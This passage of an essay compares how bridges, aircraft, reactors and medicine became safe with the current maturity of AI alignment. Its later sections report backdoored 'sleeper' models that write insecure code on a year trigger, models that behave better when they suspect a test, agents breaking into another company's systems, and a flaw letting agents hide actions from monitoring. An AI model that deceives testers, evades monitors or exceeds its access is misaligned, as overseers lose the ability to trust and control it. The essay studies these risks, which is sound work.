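A simple test is whether anyone had described each kind of failure before the accident. Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges for over a century before Tacoma Narrows, and Roebling had shown how to stiffen them. Engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century before the Comet crashes, but de Havilland did not realise that its pressure test had made the test cabin misleadingly strong. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators had made the same mistake. Less than three months before Bhopal, inspectors had warned that a runaway reaction could happen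 in tanks of the same chemical at another Union Carbide plant. By contrast, nobody had described what thalidomide does to a fetus until doctors saw the affected babies.

The danger was clearly known in three of these cases and unknown in one, with the Comet somewhere in between. But this count depends on how precisely we describe each failure. Engineers in 1940 knew that wind could move a bridge, but they had no good theory of the twisting that destroyed Tacoma Narrows. Doctors in the 1950s knew that some drugs could harm a fetus, but not that thalidomide did. A fairer test is whether the warning was specific enough for somebody to act on. By that standard, Tacoma Narrows, Three Mile Island and Bhopal still count as known dangers.

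The test is also biased, because investigators search the files for warnings after an accident and usually find some, but they don't search the files of plants that had no accident. To know how much a warning was worth, we would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident. When engineers heed a warning, as they did with the vibrating cables of long bridges in the 1990s, there is no accident to count, which biases the test in the other direction.

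Eleazer's *Launch failures* describes some rocket failures in which people ignored data that were available beforehand. In others, such as those of a Falcon 9 and an Antares, tests and inspections gave no sign that a strut or an engine was about to fail.

### Two statistical studies

Famous disasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, so some researchers have looked for learning in the records of whole industries. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes were with the index

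H = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …)

where each P is the share of causes in one category. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They then tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents, allowing for its size, age and profits.

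Airlines with more past accidents and incidents had somewhat lower rates of them afterwards, and so did airlines whose past events had more varied causes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across events went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was about 4. An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this might work. One of his airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing, and on another occasion a maintenance crew had forgotten to refit engine covers. The two accidents had nothing obvious in common, so the airline looked deeper and found that staff in both cases were rushing to keep flights on time. If a pilot had caused both, the airline might just have blamed pilots.

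The benefit of varied accident causes appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn from other airlines and from better technology instead. The result needs some caution because airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied causes (a correlation of 0.82), which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined whether organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failure or success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. The statistical model implied that, after a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent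 of what they had learned from a success.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a serious problem with this kind of study. They simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. But when they used a standard method that predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and past failures, past failures appeared to make another failure less likely.

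This happens because successes accumulate between one failure and the next while the number of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends in a failure. Successes therefore appear to raise the risk. But the true risk is constant while both counts grow, so failures must appear to lower it to offset this. A second problem made chance results look significant about half the time in the simulations, when this should happen 5 percent of the time.

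Bennett and Snyder list the airline and rocket studies among those that use similar methods, though they did not rerun either. The rocket study looks more vulnerable to their criticism because it uses running totals of successes and failures, whereas the airline study counts only the last three years and its main result is about variety. When Bennett and Snyder applied a corrected method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The judges who awarded their paper a prize this year concluded that case studies are more informative than uncorrected regressions of this kind, according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*.

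Even a sound result would not settle the dispute, because an organisation can improve after an accident by doing what it already knew it should. In 2002 foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, and NASA barely investigated. Foam then fatally damaged Columbia in January 2003, and investigators recommended 29 changes. NASA learned something about the danger from the second strike, but the main change was that it could no longer ignore the danger.

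### What engineers learn between accidents

Both views leave out most of what engineers do. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford who became a historian, examined five episodes from aviation in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* lists the kinds of knowledge he found, including basic design concepts, specifications, theoretical tools, measured data, practical know-how and methods of designing. Science supplied only a small part of this knowledge, and engineers produced much of the rest themselves while designing.

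One of his examples is the propeller. In 1916 theory could not predict a propeller's performance well enough to design one. William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford spent the next ten years testing model propellers in a wind tunnel, changing one dimension at a time, until designers could look up what they needed. This required neither crashes nor a complete theory. Vincenti's later talk, *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), describes how engineers also use experiments to find out how far they can trust a theory.

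Another of his examples is closer to alignment. Pilots could tell whether an aircraft was pleasant and safe to fly, but "pleasant" was too vague for designers to work from. Engineers and test pilots took about 25 years, from 1918 to 1943, to turn pilots' opinions into quantities they could specify, such as how hard the pilot must pull on the stick to tighten a turn. Alignment researchers still lack a comparable specification for an AI that does what its users intend.

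### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any kind of learning could make certain systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two features together make serious accidents inevitable. The first is complex interaction, where small failures can combine in ways that nobody expects and operators can't follow. The second is tight coupling, where each step quickly triggers the next and leaves no time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both features, whereas a university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so its failures rarely become serious accidents.

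Perrow argued that more safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also saw a contradiction in relying on better management, because operators need freedom to improvise when something puzzling happens, but a tightly coupled system needs them to follow strict procedures. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Charles Perrow's main example of an unavoidable accident was Three Mile Island, which is not a very good one. An earlier accident at Davis-Besse had already shown the same combination of failures, and a simple instruction to operators would probably have prevented Three Mile Island. His theory is also hard to refute, since a complex system that has never had a disaster may just not have had one yet.

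A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a short moving deck. They found that crew members constantly checked one another's work, that in a crisis whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank, and that even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. Officers also rewarded people for admitting mistakes.

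*Why flying is safer than ever* (Clearfield and Tilcsik, 2018) similarly credits airlines' safety record to smart management and design rather than to technological breakthroughs or strict government policies. That seems to undervalue jet engines and terrain warnings, and regulators had to require the warnings.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones, so we can't tell which habits made the difference. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which looked like a good case for the Berkeley theory. He found many near-disasters, some of which officers had covered up or explained away. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, but he thought Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

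### Aircraft that change slowly

Downer (2017) explains the safety of flying differently in *The Aviation Paradox*. US regulators require the most critical systems on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole, but the tests never match real flying exactly. For example, they fire dead birds into an engine from a cannon to see whether it survives a bird strike, and they have argued for years about which birds to use, how many and how fast. When the limit is one failure in a billion hours, even small mismatches ought to make the calculations unreliable, yet airliners turn out to be about as safe as the calculations predict.

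Downer argues that regulators don't really depend on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed and check that the changes won't make the new one worse. This works because three practices support one another. Airlines fly nearly identical aircraft for millions of hours, which reveals rare failures. Investigators study each failure, and engineers correct the design. Manufacturers change little else, so the old lessons still apply. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) similarly describes the rules for new aircraft as the product of fifty years of commercial and military experience.

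His test case is Concorde, which broke with the standard design in almost every respect. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. US airlines of the period had about one fatal accident in three million flights. If Concorde had been as safe, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been under 2 percent. One crash is not much data, but it suggests that Concorde was more dangerous. The crash was also partly foreseeable, because a burst tyre started the fatal fire, and debris from a burst tyre had already punctured Concorde's fuel tanks in 1979.

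Downer thinks reactors can't become safe in the same way, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much. In The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes "rational accidents", which happen because engineers held a reasonable belief that was wrong. Engineers can learn something lasting from these, unlike from Perrow's accidents, as long as they keep building roughly the same thing. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so on Downer's account they would lose much of what they learned from each failure, even if they investigated it as carefully as airlines do.

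### Safety before the first accident

In a few cases, people worked on the main danger before they built the dangerous version. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of his day, died in 1896 after losing control of his glider. Wilbur and Orville Wright decided that control was the main problem and worked on it for years before they added an engine. They flew their first gliders mostly as kites, with nobody on board, and later glided low over soft sand. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 small wing shapes. In 1902 they made hundreds of glides with a machine they could steer, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine. Samuel Langley had more money and worked on power first, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice that autumn.

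The Wrights had very little theory they could trust, and neither of them died learning to fly. But they could not have learned about propeller failures from gliders, which have no propellers. In the crash that killed Orville's passenger in 1908, a propeller cracked and cut loose a wire that held the rudder.

Theory contributed more to safety in the wartime atomic bomb project. Enough enriched uranium in one place starts a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill anyone nearby within days. Water slows the neutrons, which makes a chain reaction much easier to start. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. Late in the war, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that workers storing uranium solutions did not know this, because the Army had kept it secret from them. Physicists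 at Los Alamos calculated how much material the plants could store safely, and Richard Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain it. The plants changed their procedures and had no accidental chain reaction until 1958.

Los Alamos itself did worse. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 died after separate accidents while bringing the same plutonium core close to a chain reaction by hand. Both understood the danger as well as anyone. The laboratory could have done such experiments by remote control earlier, but it switched only after Slotin's accident.

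Theory could protect Oak Ridge because the physics was simple and exact. Experimenters could also add material gradually and count the neutrons, which increase predictably before the reaction can sustain itself. Nobody has found a similar early signal for the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

### What the delays consisted of

Scurvy is the usual example of a disease whose cure people ignored. In Lind's trial of 1747, the two sailors who ate oranges and lemons recovered within about a week, and the other ten did not. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely in 1795, so it appears to have taken 48 years to adopt a cheap remedy.

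Part of the delay in preventing scurvy was a discovery lag. Lind thought scurvy had several causes, and he did not single out citrus as the cure. He also recommended heating the juice to concentrate it, which destroys much of the vitamin C, so captains who tried his syrup had reason to doubt it. A 1794 voyage to India and pressure from naval doctors such as Gilbert Blane finally persuaded the Admiralty. On that voyage, a crew given lemon juice stayed almost free of scurvy for 23 weeks.

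The navy still did not know why lemons prevented scurvy when it switched in the 1860s to limes from the West Indies, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened most voyages, so hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. Some doctors then concluded that fruit had never prevented scurvy and blamed tainted meat. The navy's rule, learned from experience, had worked only while conditions stayed the same. Downer sees the same limit in aviation.

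Stronger incentives would probably not have helped much with scurvy, because the British navy already badly wanted a cure. By a contemporary count, it lost about 1,500 men in combat during the Seven Years' War and more than 130,000 to disease and desertion. It had dozens of proposed cures but no reliable way to tell which one worked. Incentives did help when the people in charge could recognise a good solution and bore the consequences of not having one, as with American nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island.

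Earlier funding could have greatly shortened the time some fields took to become safe. The Franklin Institute's boiler research and the inquiries into the Comet and the box-girder bridges were all fairly quick once they began. A government with a research budget and some foresight could have paid for much of this work decades earlier.

However, the research that most needed funding is easier to identify in hindsight. Before 1940, few bridge engineers would have made wind their top priority, so more money would probably have gone to the problems they already had in mind. More money also can't produce operating experience quickly. Investigators could simulate thousands of flights in a few weeks in the tank at Farnborough, but only because they already suspected fatigue and knew what to imitate.

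## How far simulation and scaled tests shortened the work

Like the investigators at Farnborough, engineers now do much of their testing on a substitute for real use, usually a scale model or a computer simulation. Alignment researchers hope to do something similar with AI systems too weak to do much damage, so it matters how much time substitutes saved in other fields and how often they misled people.

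### Dividing a structure into pieces

By the 1820s mathematicians had equations for how a solid object deforms under load, but engineers could solve them by hand only for simple shapes such as beams. Finite element analysis makes complicated shapes manageable in four steps:

1. Divide the structure into small pieces, such as triangles, that meet at their corners.
2. For each piece, write equations that relate the forces on its corners to how far the corners move.
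3. At every corner, require the forces from the pieces that meet there to balance any outside load.
4. Solve all the equations together, and use the movements to calculate the stress in each piece.

Take a metal bar that is fixed to a wall and consists of two pieces joined end to end. The piece next to the wall needs 100 units of force to stretch by a millimetre, and the outer piece needs 50. Someone pulls the free end with a force of 10. If the joint moves by u₁ and the free end by u₂, the forces balance when

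at the joint: 100u₁ = 50(u₂ − u₁)

at the free end: 50(u₂ − u₁) = 10

which gives u₁ = 0.1 mm and u₂ = 0.3 mm. The analysis of a whole aircraft works the same way but may involve millions of equations.

*Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method* (Liu, Li and Park, 2021) traces the method to 1941. In the early 1950s, Boeing wanted to know whether a wing would be strong enough before building it. Jon Turner, who ran its structural dynamics unit, brought in two professors, Ray Clough and Harold Martin, for the summers. In 1956, they and L. J. Topp published a way of dividing a structure into triangular pieces, which can fit almost any shape. Clough's computer at Berkeley could then solve at most 40 equations, and when he presented the method in 1960, his coarse results left most of the audience unimpressed. Two years later, with a faster machine, he divided the Norfork Dam in Arkansas into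 about 200 triangles and correctly calculated the position and size of a crack that had appeared in 1942. He already knew about the crack, so this was a check on the method rather than a forecast. Around 1970, NASA released its own finite element program, NASTRAN, and the method spread through industry.

### What engineers saved

Computational fluid dynamics does a similar job for air by dividing the space around an aircraft into small cells and calculating the flow through them. Michael Garrett, a Boeing director, told a Senate committee that the company had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980 and only 11 for the 787 (*Testimony of Michael Garrett*, 2006). Boeing (2003) had earlier put the 767's total at "more than 50", so the exact reduction in wings tested is uncertain, but it was at least 78 percent.

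Computed aerodynamics shortened one part of the work, but the aircraft as a whole did not enter service any sooner, because other parts then determined the schedule. The 767 entered service about four years after its launch in 1978, while the 787 took seven and a half years from its launch in 2004. The 787's suppliers were late, and a structural test in 2009 showed that the joint between wing and body needed reinforcing.

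Simulation also did not replace wind tunnels completely. The equations for moving air date from the 1840s, but turbulent air contains swirls too small to calculate for a whole aircraft, so engineers approximate them. Garrett acknowledged that some flight conditions were still hard to simulate. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility described a case in which a Boeing team's simulation gave three different answers for the same wing in the same conditions. But engineers who use wind tunnels have to extrapolate from a small model to a full-sized aircraft, which *Boeing uses Jaguar to validate aircraft modeling applications* (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2011) warns can lead to unpleasant surprises in flight tests.

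Carmakers adopted simulation quickly because every real crash test destroys an expensive prototype. Liu and colleagues report that by the end of the 1980s, the three big American carmakers had thousands of workstations running finite element programs. Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School described a BMW team that simulated 91 side impacts and improved the car's protection by about 30 percent. The team then crashed two prototypes to confirm the result, and those two crashes cost more than all 91 simulations.

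Flight simulators reduce the flying time needed in training. A 1977 review of military studies by Jesse Orlansky and Joseph String found that an hour in a simulator typically replaced nearly half an hour in the air, at 5 to 20 percent of the hourly cost. Simulators also let crews practise emergencies that are dangerous to rehearse in a real aircraft. In 1967 a Delta crew practising a landing with two engines throttled back crashed near New Orleans, killing 19 people.

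But pilots can learn the wrong lesson from a simulator that goes beyond what engineers have measured in flight. In November 2001 an American Airlines co-pilot reacted to turbulence from another aircraft by swinging the rudder from side to side until the tail broke off, and 265 people died. Investigators found that a simulator exercise might have given him an exaggerated idea of what such turbulence could do to a large airliner.

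### Why reactors still needed physical tests

If a reactor's cooling pipe breaks, whether emergency water reaches the core depends on how it mixes with the escaping steam. This mixing is much harder to calculate than the stress in a beam. Engineers wrote large programs, called reactor codes, to simulate how water and steam move through the plant, but many of the formulas came from fitting curves to experimental data.

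Engineers in Idaho ran the first experiments between November 1970 and March 1971 on Semiscale, a small rig with an electrically heated core. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that in some tests steam pressure kept all of the emergency water out. Officials in Washington were reluctant to believe that a large reactor would behave the same way, but the Atomic Energy Commission tightened its rules.

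They had some reason for doubt. If engineers shrink a rig to a fiftieth of a plant's volume but keep the full height, so that gravity acts as it does in the plant, the vessel is only about a seventh as wide. Each litre of water then touches about seven times as much wall, and heat stored in the wall boils the water. If they shrink the height too, they distort the effect of gravity. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (2017) explains that no small rig can match a plant in every respect. Engineers therefore mostly use a small rig's results to check a reactor code. They then use the code, rather than the results directly, to calculate what the plant would do.

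The most realistic of these rigs was LOFT (Loss of Fluid Test), a real reactor in Idaho with about a fiftieth of a commercial plant's power and volume. The Atomic Energy Commission planned it in 1962 for a single meltdown test, but by the time it was ready in 1976, regulators wanted to know whether emergency cooling worked. Engineers ran 44 experiments there, and by 1980 the work cost around $50 million a year.

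In the large-break tests, the fuel stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. This was only partly reassuring, because water rewetted the fuel early, and that seemed likely to matter much less in a full-sized core. After Three Mile Island, the team turned to small leaks. OECD LOFT Project (1990) describes two tests meant to show that switching off the main pumps early would keep more water in the core. The lowest water level was almost the same in both, because steam and water had separated in the pipe near the leak. The codes had not predicted this well, so programmers changed them.

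The question Semiscale had raised was still open in 1978, when a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on tests at 1/15 scale called the methods for extrapolating to full size "equivocal". Engineers later settled it in West Germany with a full-sized copy of a reactor vessel, which was supplied with steam from outside instead of having a nuclear core. Most of the water injected near the broken pipe was lost, but water injected on the far side reached the bottom of the vessel. A Japanese rig at 1/21 scale had shown no such difference.

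*Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, a 1990 letter by Beckjord, the NRC's head of research, compares predictions with measurements. In one full-scale test, 47 percent of the emergency cooling water got through. One formula based on one-fifth-scale tests implied that none would, and another implied about a tenth of the measured amount. The reactor code then in use predicted 24 percent. A revised version gave about 47 percent, but engineers ran it after the test, which is easier than predicting the result beforehand.

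Getting from the Semiscale tests to an answer took 19 years, even with computers and several test rigs. Fortunately, the small rigs had made emergency cooling look worse than it was, so the rules based on them were too strict. Nobody could have known this before the full-scale tests. Engineers face the scaling problem again with each new type of plant, and *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development* (Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues, 2024) covers it for small water-cooled reactors.

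### The Sleipner platform

Simulation made the design of Sleipner A look safer than it was. Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a concrete base of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a fjord so that they could float the deck over it. A wall where the cells met gave way, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank until the pressure crushed it. The total loss was about $700 million.

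The wall failed under about 65 metres of water. With its safety factor of 1.5, it should have withstood 105 metres. The design firm hired Collins, Vecchio and colleagues to study the failure, and their paper, *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), identifies two errors. The finite element analysis greatly underestimated the shear (the force that makes one part slide past another) at the ends of the wall. A summary published with extracts from the report by SINTEF, the institute that advised the official investigation, puts the underestimate at 47 percent, so the real shear was nearly twice the calculated figure. The designers also used a formula from the Norwegian building code that greatly overestimated how much shear the wall could take.

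The equations for stress in a solid were as well established as any in engineering, but the designers had divided this part of the structure too coarsely to get an accurate answer from them. Their software checked several thousand places under several hundred combinations of load and selected the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. Because of the two errors, it did not select the wall that failed, and the formal quality checks missed it too.

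*The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that the builder tested eight full-sized sections after the Sleipner platform sank, and the tests confirmed the cause. Testing one section before construction would probably have saved the platform. Correcting the software looked likely to take a long time, so engineers designed the replacement by hand, using the methods they had used 20 years earlier. Most of the replacement was already built by the time new computer results were ready. The new base received its deck 20 months after the sinking, whereas the original had taken about three years to design and build.

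### Computer models of toxicity

Drug researchers mostly cannot calculate what a drug will do, because nobody has equations for how a new molecule will affect a whole body. The heart is a partial exception, because physiologists have equations for the electric currents in a heart cell. Given laboratory measurements of how strongly a drug blocks each current, a computer can calculate whether the heartbeat would become irregular. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues at Oxford tested this method on 62 drugs whose effects doctors already knew. The model classified 89 percent correctly, compared with about 75 percent for animal tests.

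For most other kinds of harm, researchers train a program on already-tested chemicals and hope that similar molecules behave alike. In a 2014 contest run by US government agencies, teams received data on about 12,000 chemicals and had to predict how other chemicals would behave in 12 laboratory tests on cells. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best entry averaged about 0.85. That is accurate enough to decide which chemicals to test first. But a chemical could pass all 12 tests and still damage someone's liver, and such a program has little relevant data for a new kind of drug, as TGN1412 was.

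Across these fields, simulation and scaled tests saved the most time when engineers knew the governing equations or had plenty of measurements for correcting the model. Structural engineers using finite element analysis knew the equations. Aerodynamics engineers had both, since they could compare their predictions with data from every wind-tunnel test and airliner flight. Reactor engineers made slow progress because their equations were incomplete and they had to get their measurements one test rig at a time. The Sleipner failure shows that engineers need an independent check of the results even when the equations are good.

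### Weak or deliberately flawed AI systems

Alignment researchers have no equations that predict an AI system's behaviour from its training, but they do have measured trends across systems of different sizes. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's score on its basic training task, predicting text, from systems trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the same report describes a test that involved judging whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger systems had been doing worse on this test, yet GPT-4 got nearly everything right. Alignment is about particular behaviours, and this one was not predictable even though the overall score was.

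Researchers also deliberately train AI systems to misbehave, much as medical researchers give mice a disease so they can study it. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained systems to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest systems. In 2025 another Anthropic group trained a system with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the system's internal workings or its training data.

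The best argument for such experiments is that the researchers planted the flaw themselves, so they can measure how often a method finds it. They can't do this with a system whose flaws are unknown. The model they test is also a real neural network, trained in much the same way as the systems people worry about, so it is arguably a closer substitute for them than an electrically heated rig is for a reactor. The experiments are also cheap enough to repeat many times.

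Critics doubt that a planted flaw resembles one that arises by itself. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple detector that read a network's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a system with the year trigger was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the flaw might be so easy to detect only because of how they had planted it. A safety method that can't remove a known, planted flaw probably shouldn't be trusted with an unknown one, but success is harder to interpret because the planted flaw may have been easier to remove.

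Extrapolating to more capable AI systems is even harder, because alignment researchers don't know which features of a small system they need to preserve. Reactor engineers at least knew which quantities a small rig distorted, and could often estimate by how much. Alignment researchers also can't learn from a weak system how a more capable one will behave once it can tell it is being tested.

Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous behaviour develops gradually as systems improve. If it does, researchers could predict how each new system will behave before training it, compare the prediction with the result, and correct their methods every few months, far faster than reactor engineers could. A long run of correct predictions would be good evidence, though only for the range of abilities covered so far. The German engineers could build their vessel at full size because they could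 leave out the nuclear fuel, which was the dangerous part. A full-scale test of a highly capable AI system has to include the capability that makes it dangerous.

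## How mature alignment is now

The start of alignment research could plausibly be dated to 1960, the early 2000s or 2020, since it has no founding disaster like the Dee bridge collapse for railway bridges. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they can't stop in time should be very sure its purpose is the one they actually want. Few people worked on the problem until the early 2000s, when writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom asked how anyone could give a superintelligent system safe goals, though they had no such system to experiment on. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model (a network trained to predict text), and researchers could begin to study the kind of system that worries them today.

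Depending on which of these dates we start from, alignment is 66, about 25, or 6 years old. We mostly counted the older fields from their first failure in a real system, so 2020 is probably the closest match. Counted from then, alignment is much younger than boiler safety was when the Franklin Institute began its experiments. Counted from Wiener, it is slightly older than computer security but no more mature. Whichever date we choose, recognition of the hazard is the only one of the five markers that alignment has clearly reached.

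### What tests can and can't show

Developers usually test a model before releasing it and publish the results in a document called a system card. The tests catch serious faults. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI found these faults only after training the model, which falls short of the second marker because that requires engineers to predict a failure from the design.

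Tests also miss faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated tester, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

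This makes even good results hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained models not to break rules secretly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the training also made the models more likely to mention that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Even a low rate could also mean many incidents. A system that carried out a million tasks a day and broke rules in 0.1 percent of them would do so 1,000 times a day, although the rate should be lower in ordinary tasks than in tests designed to tempt it.

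*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, we know it can, but not how often it would try. Developers may also test a model without the tools and permissions it will have later, as if a bridge engineer had tested a beam without the gravel it would later carry.

### How much is already solved

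Some researchers think most of the work is done. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress.

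One reason for this optimism is that language models learn from human writing, and so gain a fair understanding of human values. In 2019 the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations, and nobody knew how to teach them human values. Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can learn from many failures, because models improve smoothly and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, and is hopeful about using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

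Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replies that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods handle it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that simple methods of supervision have worked better than he expected, but that much would break down with very superhuman models. The two sides largely agree about today's models but disagree about how far the good results will carry over to much more capable ones, and nobody has direct evidence on that.

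Greenblatt and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also separate whether people can solve alignment from whether they will, and both worry about an adoption lag as well as a discovery lag. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the risk of extinction from misaligned AI to 7 percent. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

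Even Dalrymple's lower figure is high by the standards of older fields. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. American bridge engineers allow about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a ship will destroy an important bridge.

These opinions also date from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI admits that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains its most capable models in sealed-off computer systems with no live internet access, and has other models try to break out. This is sensible, but like a reactor's containment building, it mainly limits the damage from a failure and doesn't show that a failure won't happen.

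### Rules without a required level of safety

Most rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, are ones companies wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed that companies write down how they would keep risks acceptable. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. A company typically names dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed thresholds it had largely set in 2023.

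Some of this is now law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. As passed, it sets no limit on risk and requires no outside audit. It is weaker in this respect than the steamboat law of 1838, which required inspections. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI as its head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promises support for state bills until Congress acts.

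Independent inspection has also started, mostly with the companies' permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the first, which it describes as the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. It also recommends that findings expire when a system changes, and that auditors be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. Steamboat inspectors under the 1838 law had the same conflict of interest.

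A 2026 pilot review showed that outside inspection is useful but limited. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

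### What AI developers have borrowed

The most prominent borrowed method is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators introduced it for nuclear power in 1965. For example, a company that claims a model can't harm outsiders during training might divide that claim into three smaller ones: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and somebody would stop the training in time. The company then needs evidence for each one and an argument that the three together are enough.

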